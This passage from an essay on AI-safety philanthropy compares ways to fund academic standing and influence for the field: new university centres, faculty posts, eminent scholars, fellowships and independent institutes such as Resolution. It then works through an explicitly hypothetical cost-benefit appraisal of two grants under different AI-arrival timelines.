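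Coefficient Giving adds the caveat that most of its work is worth doing even under long timelines, meaning that its urgent projects will mostly still be useful if AI comes late. A university asking for a ten-year professorship would want to know that slow projects are worth funding if AI comes early, and the caveat doesn't imply that.

### What faster approval can speed up

Coefficient Giving now approves some very large grants within weeks. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new research nonprofit, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

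Quick approval helps some forms of grant much more than others. Suppose a funder cuts its approval time from four months to two weeks. A 12-week fellowship would then finish about 14 weeks after the first conversation instead of 29. A lab that takes five years to become influential would do so only about 5% sooner, because hiring professors and training students take up nearly all of that time.

Deciding quickly also leaves less time to check an applicant. Before the Georgetown grant, Open Philanthropy spoke to people in defence and intelligence about Jason Matheny's standing. A grantmaker with 12 days can make some calls, but probably has to rely more on other people's existing judgments. That is easier with a famous applicant. Tsimerman had just won the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, so Coefficient Giving hardly needed to check whether mathematicians respected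 him. The medal is much weaker evidence that he can run an institute or choose good problems in AI safety.

### A centre or a professor

A new university centre can gain standing from its host on the first day, and from its director if they are well known. Other benefits can come quickly or slowly. Georgetown's founding director was in the White House after 26 months, but it was about 2020 before one of the first doctoral students at Berkeley's centre accepted a post at MIT.

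A centre also depends on its host. In 2016, Karnofsky used Nick Bostrom's work on *Superintelligence*, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as an example of research on the strategic questions AI raises. The institute closed in April 2024. Its papers are still available and its former researchers can work elsewhere, but nobody new can join it or use its name. A funder can't prevent a closure just by offering more money, because a university may also control a centre's contracts, buildings and permission to raise funds. If a host has a 5% chance of closing a centre each year, the chance that it closes the centre within ten years is about 40%. Before making a grant, a funder should therefore find out who can close the centre and whether its staff could take the remaining money with them.

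A junior faculty post is cheaper if the university has already created it, as Cambridge had for David Krueger. The hiring decision gives AI safety a standing that other academics understand. But training students and seeing other departments hire them easily takes five years or more, so a junior post is probably the worst of the main options if advanced AI arrives early.

The professor may also leave. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured job in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small AI safety group. Resolution presents this as part of his scientific reputation, and it may well have impressed people who already cared about AI safety. His old department, though, lost the colleague who could have made AI safety seem like a normal subject there. The move may have been very good for research, but if a funder had paid for his post to give AI safety standing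 in mathematics, it would have lost much of that benefit.

### A Fields medallist changes his plans

An eminent scholar needs no time to acquire standing. On 23 July 2026, at the press conference for his medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quoted him as saying that he was trying to direct people into AI safety "because I have some publicity on me now." He clearly planned to turn his reputation into influence, and he could start immediately. The prize was for work on geometry and number theory, but he also had some record in AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he had co-written a paper in 2025 on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. He also said that the best place for him to work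 on safety was inside a machine learning lab.

Less than seven weeks later, Tsimerman was the scientific director of a different organisation, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to develop methods for quantifying AI risks, learning from and working with engineers and researchers who build the most advanced models. Hemmadi writes that Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto to work at OpenAI, but Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that he founded the institute instead of taking the job. Either way, his plans changed within weeks, and although this change suited a safety funder, another might not.

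Coefficient Giving says the money is for encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That reason concerns influence, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Tsimerman seems to have described improving the field's reputation as the purpose. Because the medal came before the grant, the grant should get credit only for the mathematicians who move into AI safety, minus those Tsimerman would have persuaded while at OpenAI.

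Some of them may need persuading. *Understanding AI* interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the conference where Tsimerman received his medal. Tsimerman expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at the work they do now, but many of the others were optimistic about its effect on their own work, at least in the near future. Mathematicians who expect decades of interesting problems in their own fields have less reason to spend a semester on problems in another. If Tsimerman is right, he may recruit easily, but AI may soon be able to do much of the work his recruits came to do.

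The institute's first research semester starts in January, about four months after the announcement. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will sidestep peer review to publish ideas as quickly as possible. This makes sense on short timelines, but peer review is one of the ways outsiders decide which research to trust. Officials may read the first paper because of the medal, but the medal will also make it more embarrassing if an early result turns out to be wrong.

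### Visitors and fellows

Short fellowships are the cheapest way to start. MATS, a research programme that matches newcomers with mentors in AI safety, ran a 12-week session in the summer of 2026. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing for seven fellows would cost $189,000, slightly less than the most Krueger's lab could receive from the Long-Term Future Fund. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months, which raises the full cost but also makes them more likely to produce something useful.

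Participants in such a programme gain standing mainly from their mentors. Having worked with one might impress a safety research group, but a minister is unlikely to have heard of the mentor or the newcomer. Participants rated the previous MATS session 9.4 out of 10, which suggests that the programme treats them well. It would be more informative to know how many were working on AI safety two years later, and how many would have been doing so without the programme.

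Visits by established academics cost more and work through the departments they already belong to. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* describes a six-week programme in late 2025 aimed at understanding the risks of neural networks from a mathematical perspective. A visiting professor returns to a department where colleagues already trust their judgement and students may ask them for thesis topics. The host doesn't have to create a post, and nobody has to persuade a university that AI safety deserves one.

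Tsimerman's institute combines this with an eminent scholar's ability to attract others. Its $10 million comes to about $333,000 for each of the 30 visitors. That is an upper limit on the cost of a one-semester visit, since some of the money will presumably pay for staff and later semesters. Suppose the visitors come from 30 different departments, and three go home and start supervising theses on AI safety. Three departments would then have a supervisor in the subject within a year, at less than $3.4 million each, without waiting for a faculty vacancy, though the theses would still take years. But if all the visitors return to their old problems, the institute will have paid for a semester of their time and done very little for the academic standing of AI safety.

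### Resolution

Resolution gets much of its standing from its leaders. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind on training language models with human feedback, which is now the main method for making them behave as their developers want. Resolution launched in June 2026 and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. It wants to use mathematical theory and experiments to find principled reasons for trusting an AI system, and to have AI do a large part of the research.

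Coefficient Giving says it made the grant to scale up rigorous alignment research. That reason is about the research rather than the reputations of Resolution's leaders, though Resolution counts those reputations as an advantage in attracting world-class theorists.

Resolution's reasons for staying outside the AI companies have more to do with influence. Its researchers hope to show that alignment is possible, but they may find evidence that it is very difficult. "We might need to yell," they write, and they think that would be easier from outside. They also think safety research at the companies has collapsed into too few approaches. How seriously officials took a warning from a group like Resolution would depend heavily on its standing, because few of them could check the mathematics.

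Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is about 29 times the size of the one that launched the Berkeley centre. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit. Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. This is a sensible way to make a large grant quickly, because the funder can hold back about a third of the money until it has seen how the first year or two go. A funder could encourage academic credibility in the same way, by making part of a grant conditional on, say, how many academics from outside the field agree to review the work.

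Resolution contrasts its approach with research at "academic speed". It points out that if groups in different organisations share ideas only every six months, they will have few exchanges before superintelligence arrives, or about six if it arrives in three years. Putting the researchers in one building could help a lot, and doing so outside a university avoids the risk that the university might close the project.

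Although Resolution is independent of universities and AI companies, Coefficient Giving is its only funder at first, so it is open to the same suspicion as Redwood Research. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later, and it expects the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's flotation to bring more philanthropic money into the field. That might make it less reliant on one donor, but money from an AI company's foundation or shareholders would hardly make it look more independent, since it may need to criticise AI companies. It may also need these companies' permission to use their most advanced models.

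The position of Paul Christiano, who leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is even more complicated. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he co-invented training with human feedback at OpenAI and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He still advises the agency and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He earned much of his standing in a company and in government, and it gives him access to both. It also gives sceptics several reasons to question his independence, although he gave his recent lectures on AI takeover only on his own behalf.

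Christiano and Irving suggest that a funder in 2026 needs a university's name less than Karnofsky did in 2016. Few people then had senior experience in AI safety outside academia and the small groups connected to effective altruism. Governments and companies now have their own experts, and a nonprofit can recruit some of them. But Resolution still can't offer a university's name to readers who value it, like the civil servants in Carey Doberstein's experiments.

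### Comparing the five forms

The times in the table are rough judgements based on these cases. The costs are for particular grants, which fund very different amounts of work.

| Form | Time before much influence | Example of cost | Source of standing | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New university centre | Two to five years | $5.6 million at Berkeley; $55 million at Georgetown | The university and the director | The director leaves, or the university closes it |
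| Junior faculty post | Five years or more | Up to $200,000 on top of Krueger's existing post | The university's decision to hire | The professor leaves, or graduates find no posts |
| Eminent scholar | Weeks to months | $10 million to start Tsimerman's institute | A reputation from earlier work | The scholar's plans change, or the reputation doesn't carry over to AI safety |
| Short fellowship or visit | Months for research; a year or more for any effect on departments | $27,000 plus living costs for a MATS fellow | Mentors, or the department a visitor returns to | Participants go back to their old work |
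| Independent body | Months to two years | $108–160 million for Resolution | Its leaders' records | The leaders leave, or critics distrust its funder |

A funder can also avoid most of the build-up by enlarging a group that people already respect. Coefficient Giving has recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. It says the Epoch money is more than double its support for the group over the previous four years. The same approach would work for a university centre, though neither of these groups is one. Extra money for Berkeley could pay for visitors next term, whereas a new centre would first need a director, offices and an agreement with a university. The gain in standing might be small, because people who already respect a centre don't necessarily respect it more when it hires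 ten researchers.

### Who will found the next one

A grantmaker can approve an institute in 12 days only if somebody suitable is available to run it, and the slow forms of grant provide many of the people for the fast ones. Tsimerman co-founded his institute with Andrew Critch of the Berkeley centre, which Open Philanthropy had helped to launch ten years earlier. Murfet trained and built his reputation in university mathematics before he joined Timaeus.

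Resolution accepts that it could make such people harder to find. It says a lack of experienced researchers is already one limit on how quickly funders can spend money, and that it will try to hire some of the same people other new groups need. It pays well above academic and nonprofit norms, so some of its hires may come from universities. It doesn't currently plan to hire early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, and it worries that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. It is looking for ways to help them, such as positions similar to postdocs, and a small part of its grant is for funding other groups. A funder that supports both Resolution and a young professor's lab should therefore check that Resolution isn't hiring people away from the lab.

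Some other funders still pay for basic research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes a programme that includes methods for overseeing AI systems with superhuman abilities when people can't directly judge whether the systems' work is correct or safe. One of its projects is a step towards a "cautious" scientist AI that could act as a guardrail for more powerful models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including the California Institute of Technology for a tool to detect biological threats. The average grant is roughly $450,000, enough for a research project but far too little to endow a professorship. These programmes can keep academics working on AI safety for a few years, but a young researcher who wants a career in it will usually need a permanent university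 job.

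## A worked comparison of two grants

Two imaginary grants of $2 million each can show how the parts of an appraisal fit together. One founds a university centre, and the other backs an eminent scholar who can start immediately. All the inputs, including the chances that AI arrives, are invented, so only the method applies to real decisions.

The centre has no influence in its first two years, half its full influence in the third, and full influence from the fourth year to the tenth. The scholar has full influence for three years and none afterwards. A year of full influence is worth the same for both. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending, also uses ten years as the standard horizon for most proposals that don't involve buildings or infrastructure.

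If AI never arrived, the centre would provide 7.5 full years of influence and the scholar three. To allow for AI, the appraiser multiplies each year's influence by that year's survival probability and adds up the results.

### Three timelines

The table uses three constant yearly chances of arrival.

| Year | Centre's influence | Scholar's influence | Survival at 30% a year | Survival at 10% a year | Survival at 3% a year |
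|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 49.0% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 34.3% | 72.9% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 24.0% | 65.6% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 16.8% | 59.0% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 11.8% | 53.1% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 8.2% | 47.8% | 80.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 5.8% | 43.0% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.0% | 38.7% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.8% | 34.9% | 73.7% |
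| Centre's expected full years | | | 0.91 | 3.79 | 6.12 |
| Scholar's expected full years | | | 1.53 | 2.44 | 2.82 |

At 10%, for example, the scholar's three years are worth 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, or 2.44 in total. The centre's half-strength third year is worth 0.36 and its seven full years are worth 3.42, or 3.79 in total (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

The scholar is the better choice at 30%, and the centre is better at the other two rates. The two are equally good at about 19% a year, which implies a median wait of 3.3 years. If both grants start in January 2027, the centre is the better choice for anyone who assumes a constant rate and has a median later than spring 2030.

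The forecasts in *Broad Timelines* use different milestones, but most have medians later than the break-even point, which favours the centre. Toby Ord's median is 2038 and Ege Erdil's is 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo's is 2030, close to the break-even point, but his forecast has a long tail that favours the centre. Spreading his probabilities evenly within each presidential term gives the centre about 2.8 full years and the scholar about 2.2.

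### Not knowing which timeline is right

An appraiser who gives each of the three rates a one-third probability should average the results:

centre = (0.91 + 3.79 + 6.12) ÷ 3 = 3.61 full years

scholar = (1.53 + 2.44 + 2.82) ÷ 3 = 2.27 full years

Uncertainty about the rate favours the centre because wrongly choosing the scholar could lose much more influence. Choosing the scholar loses 3.30 years of influence if the 3% rate is right, while choosing the centre loses 0.63 if the 30% rate is right. For the two grants to have equal expected influence, the appraiser would need to give the 30% rate a 79% probability and split the rest equally among the other rates. Adding the 3.5% yearly discount that HM Treasury applies to most future benefits would cut the totals to 2.91 for the centre and 2.12 for the scholar, leaving the centre ahead.

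Influence may also count for more if AI comes early. The centre is ahead by 1.35 years at 10% and by 3.30 years at 3%, a total of 4.65 years, while the scholar is ahead by 0.63 years at 30%. The scholar therefore comes out ahead overall only if influence in the 30% case counts more than about 7.4 times as much as in the other two.

*Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, works through a similar choice between taking a two-year master's degree in public policy and starting work immediately. In its example, the degree makes its holder 40% more effective each year. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the graduate's five years of work at 1.4 times the normal rate equal seven years of work without the degree. The degree is clearly better when the post spreads the important decisions about AI over many years, including some after 2036. Starting work immediately is better when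 the post also triples the weight of scenarios before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third.

The post warns that these weights could be totally wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff. Still, they are a rare example of numbers from inside a funder.

A threefold weight on early scenarios is well below 7.4, but the lower weight on late scenarios matters too. Applying both weights by the date AI arrives makes the imaginary grants almost equal, at 1.75 for the centre and 1.74 for the scholar. Tripling the weight of early arrival adds only 0.22 to the scholar's score, because even the scholar has had at most one full year of influence if AI arrives before 2029. Cutting the weight of late arrival lowers the centre's score by 1.86 and the scholar's by 0.74. The close result therefore comes much more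 from the low weight on late scenarios than from the urgency of early ones.

The appraiser could also drop the three invented rates and use the post's distribution of important decisions, which is based on Ryan Greenblatt's views. Before adjusting for leverage, the centre has full influence over about 42% of important decisions and the scholar over 21%. After the adjustment, the scholar leads by about 50% to 40%. A funder who accepts these weights has a good reason to back the scholar, but one who agrees with Forethought that money has more leverage nearer 2035 should still prefer the centre.

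### Credit and harm

An eminent scholar probably has other offers, and officials would take the scholar's calls without the grant. A new centre is harder to replace. With invented counterfactual shares of 60% for the centre and 40% for the scholar, the centre's average falls from 3.61 to 2.16 and the scholar's from 2.27 to 0.91.

This correction makes the centre much more attractive on short timelines. The break-even rate rises from 19% to about 27.5% a year, which corresponds to a median wait of just over two years. At 30%, the scholar leads the centre by only 0.61 to 0.54.

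The influence may also do harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the centre's influence does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, and a 10% chance that the scholar's does. The centre's risk is higher because it sends staff into government, where the funder can't direct them. The centre's score is multiplied by 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) and the scholar's by 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1).

| Full years of influence, using invented inputs | Centre | Scholar |
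|---|---|---|
| If AI never arrived | 7.50 | 3.00 |
| Average of the three timelines | 3.61 | 2.27 |
| After the counterfactual share | 2.16 | 0.91 |
| After the chance of harm | 1.30 | 0.72 |

If both grants had the same chance of harm, and it was below 50%, the ranking would not change.

### Which input matters most

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) recommends finding "switching values", meaning how far one input has to change before an option stops being worth its cost. The same method can show when the grant to the scholar becomes better than the grant to the centre. Each row below changes only one input.

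| Input | Starting value | Value at which the two grants draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 30% timeline, with the rest split equally | 33% | 85% |
| Centre's counterfactual share | 60% | 34% |
| Scholar's counterfactual share | 40% | 72% |
| Centre's chance of harm | 20% | 33% |
| Scholar's chance of harm | 10% | None: the centre wins even at 0% |
| Value of the scholar's full year, compared with the centre's | 1 | 1.8 |
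| Influence the scholar keeps in years 4 to 10 | 0% | 55% |
| Delay in the centre's build-up, with its influence still ending in year 10 | None | Between two and three years |

The ranking is more sensitive to the centre's chance of harm than to any other probability. A rise of 13 percentage points is enough to change it, while the probability of the 30% timeline would have to rise by 52. Each point added to the chance of harm counts twice because it also takes a point from the chance of benefit. An appraiser who spends weeks on AI forecasts and an afternoon guessing the risk of harm is probably spending too little time on the risk of harm.

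The assumptions about the scholar are even less certain. A famous scholar could easily have twice as much influence in a year as a new centre at full strength, and that alone would reverse the ranking. The assumption that the scholar's influence disappears after three years is also pessimistic. Stuart Russell was eminent before Open Philanthropy funded his centre in 2016, and governments still wanted his advice in 2023. The assumption fits a scholar who soon loses interest in AI safety, so the appraiser should ask how likely that is.

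The centre's schedule is probably too optimistic. HM Treasury warns that projects usually take longer and deliver less than their planners expect, and tells public bodies to correct for this using the errors in their own past forecasts. If the centre opens two years late but still stops in year 10, its final score falls from 1.30 to 0.87. With a three-year delay, it falls to 0.68, which is below the scholar's score. A funder that has started several centres should check how late the earlier ones were.

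On these inputs, the centre is the better grant, with a score 1.8 times the scholar's. But the appraiser could be wrong by that much about several of the inputs, so the comparison does not settle which grant is better.

### Adding the research

The comparison does not yet include findings. Adding them requires a common unit, so suppose the funder would pay $1 million for a full year of useful influence. The centre's influence is then worth $1.30 million and the scholar's $0.72 million. Each grant costs $2 million, and the funder accepts any grant whose total value is at least its cost.

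The table shows three possible values for the centre's research, already corrected for timing and for what would have happened anyway.

| Value of the centre's research | Total with influence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $1.8 million | Reject |
| $1 million | $2.3 million | Fund, but only because of the influence |
| $2.2 million | $3.5 million | Fund, even with no influence |

If all the influence comes from better standing, credibility determines whether the grant is made in the second row and is a bonus in the third. More generally, it determines whether the centre gets its grant when the research is worth between $0.7 million and $2 million, and whether the scholar does when the research is worth between $1.28 million and $2 million. The table has no separate figure for credibility because that would count its value twice.

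Adam Gleave's case for Krueger's lab resembled the third row, since he thought the short-term impact was just enough to justify the grant. A funder in that position can be vague about credibility with little risk of making the wrong decision, but the risk is high in the second row, where the grant is a mistake if the influence never comes.

The funder can also work backwards from a decision to the value it implies for influence. If the research is worth $1 million, approving the centre implies that a full year of influence is worth at least $770,000. If the scholar's research is also worth $1 million, approving the scholar implies a value of at least $1.38 million. Staff may find it easier to judge whether these values are too high than to choose one themselves.

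If the funder can afford only one of the two grants, the scholar's is the better choice only if the scholar's research is worth about $570,000 more than the centre's. It may well be, because a scholar with a long record of discoveries could produce better research in three years than a new group does in ten.

### An appraisal form

Funders already use parts of such a form. GiveWell (2024), which recommends charities and grants mainly in global health, publishes forecasts on its grant pages and has put some on the forecasting site Metaculus to get outside opinions. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) shows the table that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers filled in. It had space for a percentage, a claim and a date, preferably an exact one, and for a later score of "True", "False" or "Not Assessed" with comments. One example was an 80% chance that a research institute would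 hire at least two postdocs by 1 July 2022.

The forecast in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) is a useful model for claims about reputation, but it is better to give each claim its own row and have people outside the funder judge it.

Coefficient Giving uses its scores to chart how often each grantmaker's claims come true at each level of confidence. A single grant produces too few claims for such a chart, so a funder should use the same form for all its grants.

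Before approving the grant, the appraiser writes down:

- the professors and officials whose behaviour should change, by name or by job;
- a probability for each range of dates when AI might arrive;
- the expected build-up time, years of influence, counterfactual share and chance of harm;
- the value of the research and of a full year of influence, and whether the research alone justifies the cost;
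- who will score the claims, which should be somebody who did not recommend the grant.

The rest of the form is filled in here for the imaginary centre, with invented claims.

| Claim and probability | Measure | Date | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%: the centre would not have opened without this grant | Confidential interviews with the university and the two likeliest other funders | 30 June 2027 | Another funder would have paid |
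| 80%: a director and at least five researchers are in post | The university's staff list | 31 December 2028 | No director, or fewer than five researchers |
| 70%: at least three of five named experts have used the research in their own work | Interviews, and a check of the experts' papers | 31 December 2029 | Two or fewer |
| 50%: at least eight of 30 named professors would supervise a safety thesis, up from three | The same survey before and after, here and at a similar university without a centre | 31 December 2029 | Seven or fewer, or an equal rise at the other university |
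| 40%: a named agency has changed a rule or test because of the centre's advice | Official documents, and interviews with the staff who wrote them | 31 December 2030 | No change, or the agency decided before it heard from the centre |
| 20%: the centre's influence has done more harm than good | Three outside judges, including a critic of the funder | 31 December 2031 | Two of the three say it has |

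The funder should also update its timelines every January and redo the calculation for the years that remain. After a late start, it should revise the estimate immediately rather than wait for the renewal.

It helps to decide in advance which failures would end the funding. If neither the professors nor the agency has changed by the end of 2030, the centre has not had the influence it should have had by then, even if its papers are good. The funder should then renew the grant only if the research alone is worth the full cost.
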